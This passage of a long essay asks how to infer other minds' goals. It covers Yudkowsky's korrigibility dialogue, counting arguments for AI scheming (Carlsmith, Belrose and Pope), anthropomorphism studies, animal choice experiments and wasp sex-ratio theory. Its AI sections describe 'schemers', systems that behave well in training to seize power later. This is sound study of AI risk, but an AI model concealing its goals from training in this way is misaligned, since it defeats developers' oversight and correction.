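To be a likely outcome, korrigibility needs an advantage over the other arrangements of a brain that work well. Trapaucius is right that natural selection excludes nearly all random arrangements, because they would produce a creature that dies at once. But if korrigibility and a thousand other arrangements keep children alive equally well, korrigibility still has only a 1 in 1,001 chance. Klurl compares this to producing the complete works of Shakespeare from random letters. A program that imitated how often Shakespeare used each sequence of three letters would finish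 enormously faster than one that picked letters at random, but it would still need far longer than the age of the universe.

The sum avoids the weakness of Trapaucius's joke list because its result does not depend on how finely we divide the rivals. If we split "love" into a hundred varieties, we get a hundred rivals instead of one, but each has a hundredth of the probability that "love" had, so our favourite's advantage over each is a hundred times larger. With ten rivals and an advantage of ten, splitting every rival this way gives 1,000 rivals and an advantage of 1,000, and the probability stays at 50%. The list misleads because Trapaucius splits compliance into a hundred parts and gives each part as much weight as the whole of refusal. Klurl makes the same point when he says he is putting a measure on the possibilities rather than counting them.

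This makes the argument coherent, but somebody then has to supply the measure. Klurl never works out how many good rivals korrigibility has or how strongly selection favours it over each one. We can use his figures to see what Trapaucius would have to establish, but not to infer what the fleshlings want.

Strong selection pressures do exist. Klurl and Trapaucius's customers can't predict where any tile in a new space station will go, but they are nearly certain that the station will not throw visitors into the nearest sun. They can be confident because two skilled builders are trying to please them, much as Yudkowsky could be confident that Kasparov would win because Kasparov was a skilled player trying to win. Trapaucius had no such reason to be confident about what natural selection would produce, because it was not a process aimed at pleasing him.

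Trapaucius then tries to use complexity itself as evidence. He argues that if each of Klurl's points is 90% likely to be right and there are more than ten of them, Klurl is probably wrong about something, so the fleshlings will probably be korrigible. The inference that Klurl is probably wrong about something is sound, at least if the points are independent, because ten such points have only a 35% chance of all being right. But it doesn't follow that the fleshlings will probably be korrigible. An unforeseen complication could push them towards korrigibility or towards any of its rivals, and Trapaucius needs a reason to expect it to favour the one outcome he hopes for.

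### A familiar idea is not always a simple one

People often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Trapaucius thinks he has found it. He saw fleshlings sometimes disobey their parents, but they can't reliably multiply large numbers either, so he concludes that they are presumably korrigible creatures who make mistakes. Klurl objects that anyone who counts every act of disobedience as a mistake will never notice that the fleshlings are doing something else. Similarly, an observer would have difficulty telling whether the chess beginner who keeps losing his queen is making mistakes or wants to lose it.

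Klurl also disputes that the hypothesis is simple, and says we should measure simplicity by the length of the underlying program. "Korrigibility" is a single short word in the machines' language and feels to them like a switch that is either on or off, but the switch works only because many kilobytes of code and data implement what happens when it is on. Similarly, "gratitude" is one word in English, but a program that behaved gratefully would have to recognise benefactors, remember favours and tell a favour from an accident.

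Trapaucius reasonably replies that complicated things can have simple causes. He says his parents wrote all that code because they wanted a korrigible child, and that natural selection also had something to gain from obedient children. Klurl answers that this only applies the familiar word somewhere else. A machine parent has the concept of korrigibility and aims at it, whereas natural selection has no concepts. It keeps whatever mutations happen to help, and nothing makes it choose between full korrigibility and none.

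Klurl's rule of counting bits still depends on the choice of programming language, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity did. A standard theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs that produce the same output differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the output is, because a programmer can always write an interpreter for one language in the other and then reuse the original program. This fixed number hardly matters for a very long record of data.

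For a single question about a goal, the choice of description language can matter more than anything else. Suppose the code for korrigibility takes up one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, and somebody designs a language that has it as a built-in command. The usual prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so switching to that language makes korrigibility about 2^8,000 times more likely relative to its rivals, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A forecaster whose language has the hoped-for answer built in has therefore assumed most of the conclusion.

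One remedy is to ask what is simple for the process that produces the mind. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) takes this approach for AI systems and distinguishes several meanings of simplicity. One is the length of a program in some chosen language. Another is an objective simplicity that all such measures are meant to capture. Some people may also use "simple" to mean only "likely", which makes "simpler hypotheses are likelier" true but uninformative. Carlsmith mostly uses a fourth meaning, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that a network needs to encode something. A network that saves parameters in one place can use them elsewhere to earn more reward.

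By that measure, some concepts that natural selection would have had to build from nothing are simple. Carlsmith offers a rough calculation for a language model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of its capacity goes to concepts about as complex as honesty, and it knows at least 10,000 of them, then honesty takes up at most a millionth of its capacity. A capable model needs the concept anyway to understand people, so a model that wants to be honest needs only slightly more capacity than one that just knows what honesty is. Klurl is right that a familiar concept need not be simple for an alien, but it may well be simple for a mind that has learned our concepts.

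### Objections from the dialogue's readers

On the planet, the machines find fleets of nuclear missiles, which Trapaucius had argued were impossible. The fleshlings do turn out to have love, imitation and respect. One reader complained that the dialogue makes Klurl look wise by letting his examples come true. In the reader's parody, two characters wait for a machine to display a random number. One worries that it will be 8,888,888,888, and the other thinks this improbable. The machine displays 8,888,888,888, but that doesn't make the worrier's reasoning any better.

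Another reader replied that Klurl never predicts love or nuclear missiles, but only mentions them as possibilities that Trapaucius has no grounds to rule out. A single real case refutes a claim of impossibility. Yudkowsky also had good reason to use examples that are true of humans, because readers might doubt that invented ones were possible.

The reply works against Trapaucius, who is certain, but not against someone who thought korrigibility 60% likely, because one planet without it would hardly surprise them. The story also provides no evidence of how common such planets would be. A third reader noticed that Klurl's guesses came remarkably close to human motives, and asked whether this meant that selection pressures on parents and children are stronger and more predictable than he allows. There is no way to tell from a story whose author chose both the guesses and the outcome.

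Trapaucius also objects that, by Klurl's reasoning, the planets might be obeying any of a million laws other than gravity and ought to fly off into space. Klurl replies that planets follow an exact law, and that there aren't many equally simple laws that fit past observations as well but make different predictions. A reader pointed out that Einstein's general relativity did replace Newton's theory, but it also predicts that the planets stay in orbit, and Newton's theory was accurate enough for landing on the Moon. A rough account of a mind might likewise be good enough for our purposes, and the reader suggested that people who find a current AI system fairly obedient are claiming no more than that.

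Newton's theory remained in practical use after it was replaced because it gives almost exactly the same predictions for a trip to the Moon as the newer theory. Korrigibility and love likewise give the same answer about whether a child should step back from a cliff, but different answers about a stranger who asks for iridium. N in the sum above should therefore include only the rivals that imply a different answer to our question. If 990 of 1,000 rivals would also lead the fleshlings to hand over their metal, the rough prediction that they will do so would be very safe, even though "korrigibility" would almost certainly be the wrong explanation.

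This helps more with coarse questions than with fine ones, and the truth may lie between the answers the two characters consider. One reader thought that if a robot arrived on Earth, said it had created us, and asked for 10% of our iridium and some changes to our values, it would get some iridium and some volunteers. Trapaucius wrongly declares complete victory when he finds religions on the planet, but "some of them will want to obey their creator" would have been a reasonable forecast.

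### Counting the goals of AI systems

Klurl and Trapaucius's argument is an allegory about AI, in which humans stand in for a machine whose makers hope it will obey them. Many people defend a similar pessimism about AI systems by counting goals. They start from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This implies that the space of possible goals is large, but they need a further step to get a probability.

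Carlsmith examined one such argument in detail. It concerns what he calls a "schemer", an AI system that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it or other AI systems gain power later. Developers might, for example, reward a system for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the system needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting the coins, collecting something that closely tracks them, or getting the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any of these goals could give it a reason to do well in training. According to this argument, more of the possible goals therefore belong to schemers, so training will probably produce one.

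Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we treat the restaurants as equally likely, the chance that he chose Chinese over Mexican is 91%. But Bob may have decided on Mexican food before choosing a restaurant. If we know nothing about his tastes, we might give each cuisine a 50% chance. The number of restaurants still matters a little, because a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to have an excellent one. Just as Bob might prefer one cuisine, training might favour one class of AI system over another, however many goals each class contains.

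He is persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a specific reason to think training would avoid them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They show that the same reasoning would have predicted the failure of modern machine learning. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but fails on new ones. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises must answer new examples correctly, while one that overfits can give almost any answers to them. Counting the possibilities would therefore lead us to expect training to produce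 networks that overfit.

In one example, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to each pair has about 430 million digits. The researchers trained the network on only 992 examples, and the number of ways that fit all of them has only about 4,000 fewer digits. Among those, the share that also get at least half of the other sums right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero, yet the network learned to add.

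Networks can also overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to do so, and these reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training examples but did little better than chance on new ones. Many of the bad solutions were close to the good one that ordinary training found, yet ordinary training avoided them and produced a network that got about 98.5% of new examples right.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to a common creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible sequences would work. Evolution doesn't draw proteins at random, so the count proves little. The comparison is fair to the strict counting argument but less fair to Klurl, who denies that a large number of possibilities is enough and asks how strongly the process favours one of them.

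### What should we count?

Some replies in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay defend counting, but they count the bit strings that could specify a mind instead of counting behaviours. Suppose that a string of 30 bits determines a mind. A simple behaviour needs 10 particular bits to be set correctly, and a more complicated one needs 20. The simple behaviour leaves 20 bits free, so about a million strings (2^20) produce it. The complicated one leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 strings (2^10) produce it. If we treat strings as equally likely, the simple behaviour is about a thousand times as probable, so counting strings amounts to preferring simplicity.

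In neural networks too, more parameter settings correspond to simple functions than to complicated ones. Counting settings therefore does not predict that a network trained on addition will overfit, because addition is much simpler than a long list of arbitrary answers. This answers the parody well, but it also means giving up the version of the argument that only counts goals. A long list of possible goals, such as making paperclips or staples, shows nothing until we know how many settings lead to each.

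One critic in the same discussion asked what counting contributes once we have weighted the options. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every guess at its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true figure is close to 60%. A defender replied that counting with weights is how probabilities are calculated, and that the unwanted goals outweigh the wanted ones on every reasonable weighting he could think of. He may be right, but he has to justify his weights, and pointing out that there are many more unwanted goals does not do that.

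Scheming is harder to detect in training than a wrong rule for addition, which favours the pessimists. A network that has learned the wrong rule will give a wrong answer if the developers happen to train it on a pair of numbers for which that rule fails. A competent schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so more training examples need not distinguish a goal about paperclips from a goal about staples. The commenter who made this argument added that it applies only if the system is already capable of scheming. If it isn't, counting the goals it might scheme for provides negligible evidence.

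Belrose and Pope object more fundamentally that goals may be the wrong thing to count. They quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others, which is close to Klurl's advice. If an AI system had something like a slot for its goal, and a separate engine that pursued whatever was in the slot, the goal would explain the behaviour and we might reasonably assign equal probabilities to the possible goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that training builds such systems. They expect it to produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger, which we may then choose to summarise as a goal. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, a goal describes behaviour but doesn't cause it, and a count of goals is of little use, like Trapaucius's list of percentages.

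Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that the goals of AI systems will be mixed up with their habits and abilities in this way. That weakens the counting argument, but the underlying worry can remain even if an AI system has no separate slot for goals. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. They answer that there need not be a precise fact about this, since evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Even without attributing a goal to the frog, we could still want to know what it will do in a room full of drifting black specks, just as we would want to know what an AI system will do under distribution shift. Belrose and Pope accept that such questions remain open, although they put the chance that future systems will start scheming spontaneously at about 0.1%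 or less. Discrediting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify a figure that low, so theirs also depends on their further claims about what training favours.

The 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applies Bertrand's paradox to counting goals. Anyone who counts goals has already reduced a complicated mind to a much simpler description, and this can change the proportions, just as some maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The post still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems.

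A commenter objected that the choice of description hardly matters here, because human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any description. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishing fraction would produce one with legs, and most might produce shapeless lumps of brain. Someone who had only this count would predict that clever animals almost never have legs, but evolution produces clever animals with legs quite readily. We do not know whether training can produce friendly AI systems as readily, and we can't find out by counting possible goals.

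The commenter gave the first numbers that came into his head, purely as an illustration of his view. He put the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10^9,999. He raised it to around 20% for a network that developers had first trained on a large body of data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The final figure comes almost entirely from his beliefs about training rather than from the count.

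## Reading other minds by analogy with our own

People usually guess what a dog wants by imagining themselves in its place and assuming that it wants what they would want there. This method needs only a description of the situation and the observer's own reaction to it. It produces an answer for any creature, as easily for a spider as for another person, so getting an answer is not evidence that the answer is right.

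Someone who predicts another mind's goals by analogy with their own in effect puts nearly all the prior probability on goals a human might have. That prior is good only if the other mind resembles ours in the relevant respect.

### When people anthropomorphise

Anthropomorphism is attributing human thoughts, feelings or goals to something that is not human. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) point out in *Social Cognition Unbound* that people do this to gods, computers and genes as well as to animals. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a theory of why people do it more at some times than at others.

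According to one theory, people see human qualities in non-human things partly because they know far more about humans than about anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first and they use it wherever it seems to apply. Small cues can trigger it. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives the examples of an object with eyes or a voice. People also want to understand and predict the things they deal with, and a human motive is a ready explanation. Finally, people want company, and the theory predicts that those who feel cut off from other humans will see more human qualities in non-human things.

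The last two causes concern the observer's needs. A parrot has the same goals whether or not its owner is lonely, so the owner's strong impression that it wants to comfort her is poor evidence that it does. The impression could still be true, but finding out how often such impressions are true requires testing them.

### Imagining another person's view

Other people should be the easiest minds to read by analogy, since they share our biology and often our language and upbringing. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people whether imagining another person's perspective would improve performance on various tests of understanding others, and about 68% expected that it would. They then ran 25 experiments in which participants tried to recognise emotions from faces, spot fake smiles, detect lies, or predict a partner's tastes and opinions. Participants told to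 imagine the other person's perspective did slightly worse overall, by 0.23 standard deviations, than those given no such instruction.

The last experiment also tested the alternative of asking the other person. In 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Own estimate of number right |
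|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life and wrote about it | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would get about 2.9 right. The difference between 4.90 and 3.95 could easily be due to chance, but the people who imagined their partner's day were also less accurate on average. Their predictions were off by 1.71 points on the scale, against 1.46, and that difference was statistically significant. Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, because the researchers had chosen statements with unrelated answers. The predictors had little idea how well they were doing. Those who had asked about everything got more than twice as many right as those who had imagined,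 but thought they had done only slightly better.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that trying harder to imagine someone's view makes predictions of it more accurate. They don't show that ordinary analogy is worthless. The people who received no special instructions beat random guessing, and they were presumably using some imagination too, since nobody can predict a husband's opinions without thinking about him.

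A cruder analogy can even work better. Eyal and colleagues cite an older experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own. Spouses tend to agree, so trying to allow for differences can introduce more errors than it removes. This method would presumably work very badly for a mink, whose preferences are much less like ours.

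### Judging a dog by its surroundings

We can draw an analogy from another's behaviour or from their situation. In a 2017 experiment that Eyal and colleagues describe, people guessed how someone else had felt about a series of emotionally charged pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate than those who watched the person's face on video. People also greatly overestimated how much they could tell from a face. Seeing the pictures helped because the guesser was likely to react to them much as the other person had.

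People also seem to judge dogs by the situation, though this is less reliable with dogs. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne, of Arizona State University, tested this with videos of a dog called Oliver. According to Kinship's *People Are Not Really Great at Reading Dogs' Emotions, New Study Says*, viewers who saw Oliver react to a vacuum cleaner thought he was agitated, but when the same reaction appeared alongside a leash, they thought he was joyful. Wynne concluded that there was no evidence that people "actually see the dog". Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) attributes the errors partly to people projecting human emotions onto their pets.

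Swapping the surroundings shows what viewers relied on, but not how often owners misread their dogs at home. Most dogs are probably pleased to see a leash, so an owner who looks only at the leash will usually be right, but will be wrong about the unusual dog that dreads walks. Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* also describes the study as small. In a later paper, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) note that most research has found people can readily recognise dogs' emotions, and can recognise them better than those of tree shrews. Children do worse than adults, and people from cultures where few families keep dogs may struggle, which suggests that experience with dogs helps.

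In that later work, Molinaro and Wynne blacked out the background so that viewers could see only the dog. They first used pictures to put the viewers in a good, neutral or bad mood. Pictures unrelated to animals changed the viewers' moods but not their judgements of the dogs, ScienceAlert reports. When the researchers used pictures of dogs instead, people in a good mood tended to see a sadder dog, and people in a bad mood a happier one. BBC Science Focus' *Humans are absolutely terrible at reading dog emotions, study finds* notes that we do the reverse with other people, whose emotions we tend to see as similar to our own. Projection can't be the whole explanation, because cheerful viewers would then have seen cheerful dogs, and Wynne calls the result a mystery.

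### What the chimpanzee keepers knew

The best evidence for analogy comes from people who had known their animals for years. Hebb, in *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946), described the staff of the Yerkes Laboratories, who looked after 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees and had observed nearly all of them daily for 6 to 19 years. For two years, researchers there tried to describe the animals' temperaments without human terms, but they ended up with an almost endless list of acts in which they could find no order. When the staff instead called one animal shy and another friendly, they could describe each of them quickly, and a newcomer who had heard the descriptions could handle the chimpanzees more safely than was otherwise possible.

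Hebb's evidence is the practical experience of one laboratory, where nobody counted how many attacks newcomers foresaw with the human terms and how many without them. He explains what the terms were good for using two chimpanzees, Bimba and Pati. The staff considered Bimba friendly but quick-tempered, and thought that Pati hated people. They remembered Bimba's attacks as open and provoked and Pati's as stealthy. When somebody kept a record, they found that Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, perhaps because her friendliness gave her more chances, and that she sometimes lured her victim within reach by seeming friendly.

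The staff were therefore wrong about the attacks, but they were right that Bimba and Pati differed. Between attacks, Bimba sought contact and petting, while Pati rarely did. "Quick-tempered" summarised a pattern over years that no single attack could have revealed. The staff did not realise how much they had relied on this history.

The staff sometimes declined to attribute a human motive. A chimpanzee called Shorty would become violent as someone approached, then calm down almost at once if allowed to examine the person's skin or clothing, and nobody was willing to say what his attitude was. Descriptions in human terms could also be badly wrong. The staff had long thought Frank exceptionally friendly and trustworthy, until he spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm, apparently in a friendly way, and then began to bite it.

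Many individual signs mean something different in chimpanzees and in humans. A chimpanzee may scream only to welcome approaching food, and a spluttering noise with the lips is usually friendly. Hebb began to recognise familiar emotions only after several weeks of observation. He thought people did badly in laboratory tests of recognising human emotions because they saw the subject too briefly to know what was normal for that person. They relied on the situation instead and named the emotion it would usually cause. Nearly eighty years later, Molinaro and Wynne's viewers did much the same when they watched clips of an unfamiliar dog.

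### How much similarity to assume

Hebb's staff assumed that a chimpanzee could be friendly or resentful in something like the human sense. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a stricter rule in 1894, now called Morgan's canon. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and a visitor might have thought he understood latches. But Morgan had watched him first open the latch by accident and then slowly learn to repeat the action. Tony wanted to get out on either explanation, but only the visitor would expect him to manage an unfamiliar latch.

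Morgan thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour would often be that it thinks as we do, so he did not defend his canon as a preference for simple explanations, although others often do. An explanation can also seem simple only because it is familiar, as with korrigibility.

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that it can also be a mistake to rule out in advance humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in humans. He called this "anthropodenial". *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* quotes him as saying that the closer a species is to us, the more anthropomorphism helps us understand it and the greater the danger of anthropodenial.

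The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the evolutionary reasoning behind this analogy. Suppose humans and chimpanzees both comfort the loser of a fight, and we know the human motive. If chimpanzees share that motive, it may have evolved just once, in a common ancestor. If they have a different one, the behaviour must have evolved by two separate routes. Biologists generally prefer the family tree that requires fewer changes, which gives them some reason to expect the same motive in both species.

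This reasoning doesn't support an analogy between us and an octopus. Our last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had none of the behaviours we might share, so each must have evolved twice, whether or not the motives behind it match. The same would apply to an alien that shares no ancestor with us.

Even for chimpanzees, shared ancestry gives us only some reason to infer motives like our own. Our own line has changed a great deal since it separated from theirs, and the evolutionary tree with the fewest changes is sometimes wrong. The argument also depends on the two species doing the same thing, and a chimpanzee screaming at its food shows how easily an observer could be mistaken about that. Sober pointed out that Morgan's canon protects us only from wrongly attributing a motive, not from wrongly denying one. If the two errors are equally serious, we need evidence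 about the particular species and behaviour rather than a rule that always favours the same side.

### Letting the animal choose

Asking worked better than imagining for the couples, and researchers can put some questions to animals by offering them a choice. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animal welfare, led by the zoologist Rogers Brambell, judged that fine hexagonal wire made a bad floor for hens' cages and recommended a heavier mesh. When the researchers Hughes and Black let hens choose between floors in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire. One plausible reason is that the closer mesh supports a hen's foot at more points, which is hard for people to guess because their feet are so different from a hen's.

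Later tests showed how much the result can depend on the set-up. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Marian Dawkins gave hens continuous access to a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and found no preference. When the hens had to choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run, they clearly preferred the run, but their choices depended strongly on their previous experience. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, Dawkins (1981) reported that hens cared more about the floor than about space. They would enter a cage so small that they could hardly turn round if it had litter. In *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, Lagadic and Faure (1987) had hens perform a task to change their cage, and found that litter was a low priority compared with more space. Both studies found that hens like litter and space, but they differed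 on which hens value more.

A free choice shows which of two things an animal prefers, but not how strongly. To measure that, researchers can make the animal work harder to reach each thing. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, housed eight male and eight female mink in ordinary farm cages, each with doors to seven extra compartments. Six of these each held one of the following: a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform, a second nest, a plastic tunnel, toys, or new objects every day, such as packaging and traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to check whether the mink just wanted more space. The researchers made the doors heavier in steps, from no added weight to 1.25 kilograms, and kept each weight for a week.

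They borrowed their measures from economics. One was the price elasticity of demand, which is how steeply visits fall as the price rises:

elasticity = change in log(visits) / change in log(price)

If doubling the weight of a door halved a mink's visits, the elasticity would be −1. If visits fell only from 20 to 18, it would be about −0.15, and we would say the mink regarded the compartment as closer to a necessity. Mason and colleagues also recorded the heaviest door each mink would push, the total effort it spent on each compartment, and the area under its demand curve, which reflects how much effort it would have been willing to make overall. The pool ranked first on all four measures.

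They then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 50% when the mink had no food and 34% when they had no pool, but did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The paper's manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, treats the responses to losing food and losing the pool as indistinguishable, but it gives a test statistic of 2.47, which would normally indicate a significant difference for 14 animals. Either the figure is a misprint or the mink responded more strongly to losing food. Cortisol also has a role in physical activity, and the mink that became more active without the pool tended to have larger rises, so cortisol does not measure distress alone.

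The experiment still settled whether farmed mink want water to swim in, a question people had argued about by analogy and general reasoning. Opponents of fur farming pointed out that wild mink swim and hunt, while defenders said the good health and breeding success of farmed mink suggested that they had adapted to cages. The mink in the experiment came from stock bred in captivity for more than seventy generations, yet they worked harder to reach water than for anything else on offer.

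Vinke (2001), in *Some comments on the review of Nimon and Broom*, asked whether animals born in captivity can miss what they do not know. Mason and colleagues' experiment does not answer this, because their mink had used the pool for weeks before losing access to it. A mink that has never seen a pool might feel no frustration, or might be restless without any particular goal.

Seeing a mink push through a heavy door to reach a pool doesn't tell us why it wants to get there. It may want to swim for its own sake, or it may be looking for prey. A mink with the first motive would behave differently from one with the second if both had learned that the pool held nothing to catch. More experiments could distinguish between such motives, but for each one a researcher has to think of the right alternative to test.

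Choice tests therefore correct analogy more than they replace it. The Yerkes staff were reasoning about a close relative, and they soon found out when they guessed wrong because the animal could bite them. The Brambell Committee was reasoning about hens, whose last common ancestor with us lived roughly 320 million years ago, and eight years passed before Hughes and Black's choice test contradicted it. Even then, the hens could choose only among the floors the researchers offered. Mason and colleagues could find out how much mink value a pool because they knew enough about wild mink to build one.

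## Inferring an animal's goals from natural selection

Biologists can sometimes predict what an animal will do without running a choice test, using only facts about how it lives and breeds. They list the things it could do and work out how many descendants it would leave by doing each, given what the rest of the population is doing. Then they look for the behaviour that, once everyone had adopted it, no alternative would beat by leaving more descendants. If parents pass their tendencies on to their young, and conditions have stayed much the same for many generations, most animals alive today should behave roughly that way. Whatever outcome the behaviour reliably brings about is then a candidate for the animal's goal.

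The goals this method predicts are often too obvious to test it. For example, people can guess that a hungry fox wants food without using the theory of evolution. The share of sons among an insect's young is a better test, because the theory gives exact figures that few people would have guessed.

### How many sons should a wasp have?

Most animals produce about as many sons as daughters. Ronald Fisher explained why in 1930. Every animal has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more young than the average female. Parents who tend to produce sons then have more grandchildren, and that tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. If females are scarce, the tendency to produce daughters spreads in the same way.

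This holds even where many males never mate. In some bark beetles, one male can attract several females while others die without mating. About half of these beetles are still male, although a farmer who wanted as many beetles as possible would breed mostly females.

In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) asked what happens when males compete for mates only with their neighbours. He had in mind tiny insects, many of them parasitic wasps, whose young grow up and mate on a single host, such as a fly pupa, which only the females leave to find new hosts. Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on a host, and a fraction r of each mother's offspring are sons. We can measure a mother's success as the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise, then ask whether she would do better with one more son and one fewer daughter.

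She loses the daughter, which is a loss of 1. The males also have one fewer female to fertilise, and there was a 1/n chance that one of her own sons would have fertilised that female. Her total loss is 1 + 1/n.

In return, she gets another son. There are (1 − r)/r females for every male, so he will fertilise that many on average. But he takes 1/n of those matings from his own brothers, which gains his mother nothing. At the stable share of sons, what she gains equals what she loses:

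(1 − 1/n) × (1 − r)/r = 1 + 1/n

Multiplying both sides by nr gives (n − 1)(1 − r) = (n + 1)r, and so

r = (n − 1)/(2n)

With two mothers, the share of sons is 25%. There are three females for each male, so an extra son fertilises three females but takes half of those matings from his brothers. His mother gains a net 1.5 matings, which equals her loss from having one fewer daughter. With ten mothers the share is 45%, and with many more it approaches Fisher's 50%. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

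The derivation uses no facts about a wasp's brain, which is one reason people hope to apply similar reasoning to life on other planets. It does depend on the details of how the animals breed. When Hamilton simulated two mothers with wasp genetics on a computer, the stable share of sons was between 20.5% and 21.5%, and he did not understand why it was below 25%. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, derived a best share of 3/14, or about 21%, for such species. A wasp's fertilised eggs become daughters and her unfertilised eggs become sons, so inbreeding makes her more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which lowers the best share of sons.

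### How well the wasps fit

Fig wasps are convenient for testing the formula. A mother enters a fig to lay her eggs, and in many species she dies inside, so researchers can count the dead mothers as well as their young. The last column below gives typical figures from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

| Mothers in the fig | Hamilton's formula | Corrected for wasp genetics | Typical share of sons |
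|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough | Just enough | About 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | About 50% |

These rounded figures make the fit look better than it is. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared 36 data sets from 25 species with predictions that also account for each species' level of inbreeding. The share of sons nearly always rose with the number of mothers, but the average brood had fewer sons than predicted, by 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three. Greeff and Kjellberg call the claims of a close fit exaggerated. Most studies also measure the average for a whole fig, although the theory is about each mother. In some species, up to half the eggs die before anyone can count them.

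The formula is still far more accurate than assuming that fig wasps, like most animals, have as many sons as daughters. For figs with two mothers, the share of sons under that assumption is off by more than 25 percentage points.

Greeff and Kjellberg's calculations suggest why the general pattern is easier to predict than the exact share of sons. If all other mothers lay 50% sons, a mother who is alone in her fig and lays only 10% sons raises her reproductive success by 80%. But in one of their examples with two mothers, the best number is 45 sons among 210 eggs, and a mother who lays anywhere from 42 to 48 sons loses at most about 0.1% of her reproductive success. Selection is strong enough to rule out large errors, but small differences between figs can easily shift the best number by one or two sons.

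Other wasps fit the theory less well. In one experiment that Hamilton discusses, mothers of the species *Nasonia vitripennis* laid 59% sons when they detected another wasp's eggs and had other females around them, compared with 20% otherwise. The theory predicts an increase, but Hamilton admitted that his formulas could not explain a figure as high as 59%. The theory also implies that a mother who has mated with her brother should lay fewer sons than one who has mated with a stranger. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, found that *Nasonia* mothers make no such adjustment.

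The worst failure concerns *Melittobia*, a wasp that lays its eggs on the young of other wasps and bees. In the laboratory, about 2% of its offspring are male, however many mothers share a host. *Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* calls this behaviour "scandalous" and reports that mothers who produced 10% or 20% sons did better than those with the usual share.

Jun Abe and colleagues then studied the wasps in the wild. According to JST's *A story of amazing cooperation!* (2021), mothers who had only moved to a nearby pupa shared it with relatives and laid almost only daughters. Mothers who had flown to a distant nest shared with strangers and laid more sons. Nobody had seen the second pattern before because laboratory wasps had never flown anywhere. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021)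 added cooperation between related females to Hamilton's model, which lowered the predicted share of sons but still left a large gap between the predictions and the data.

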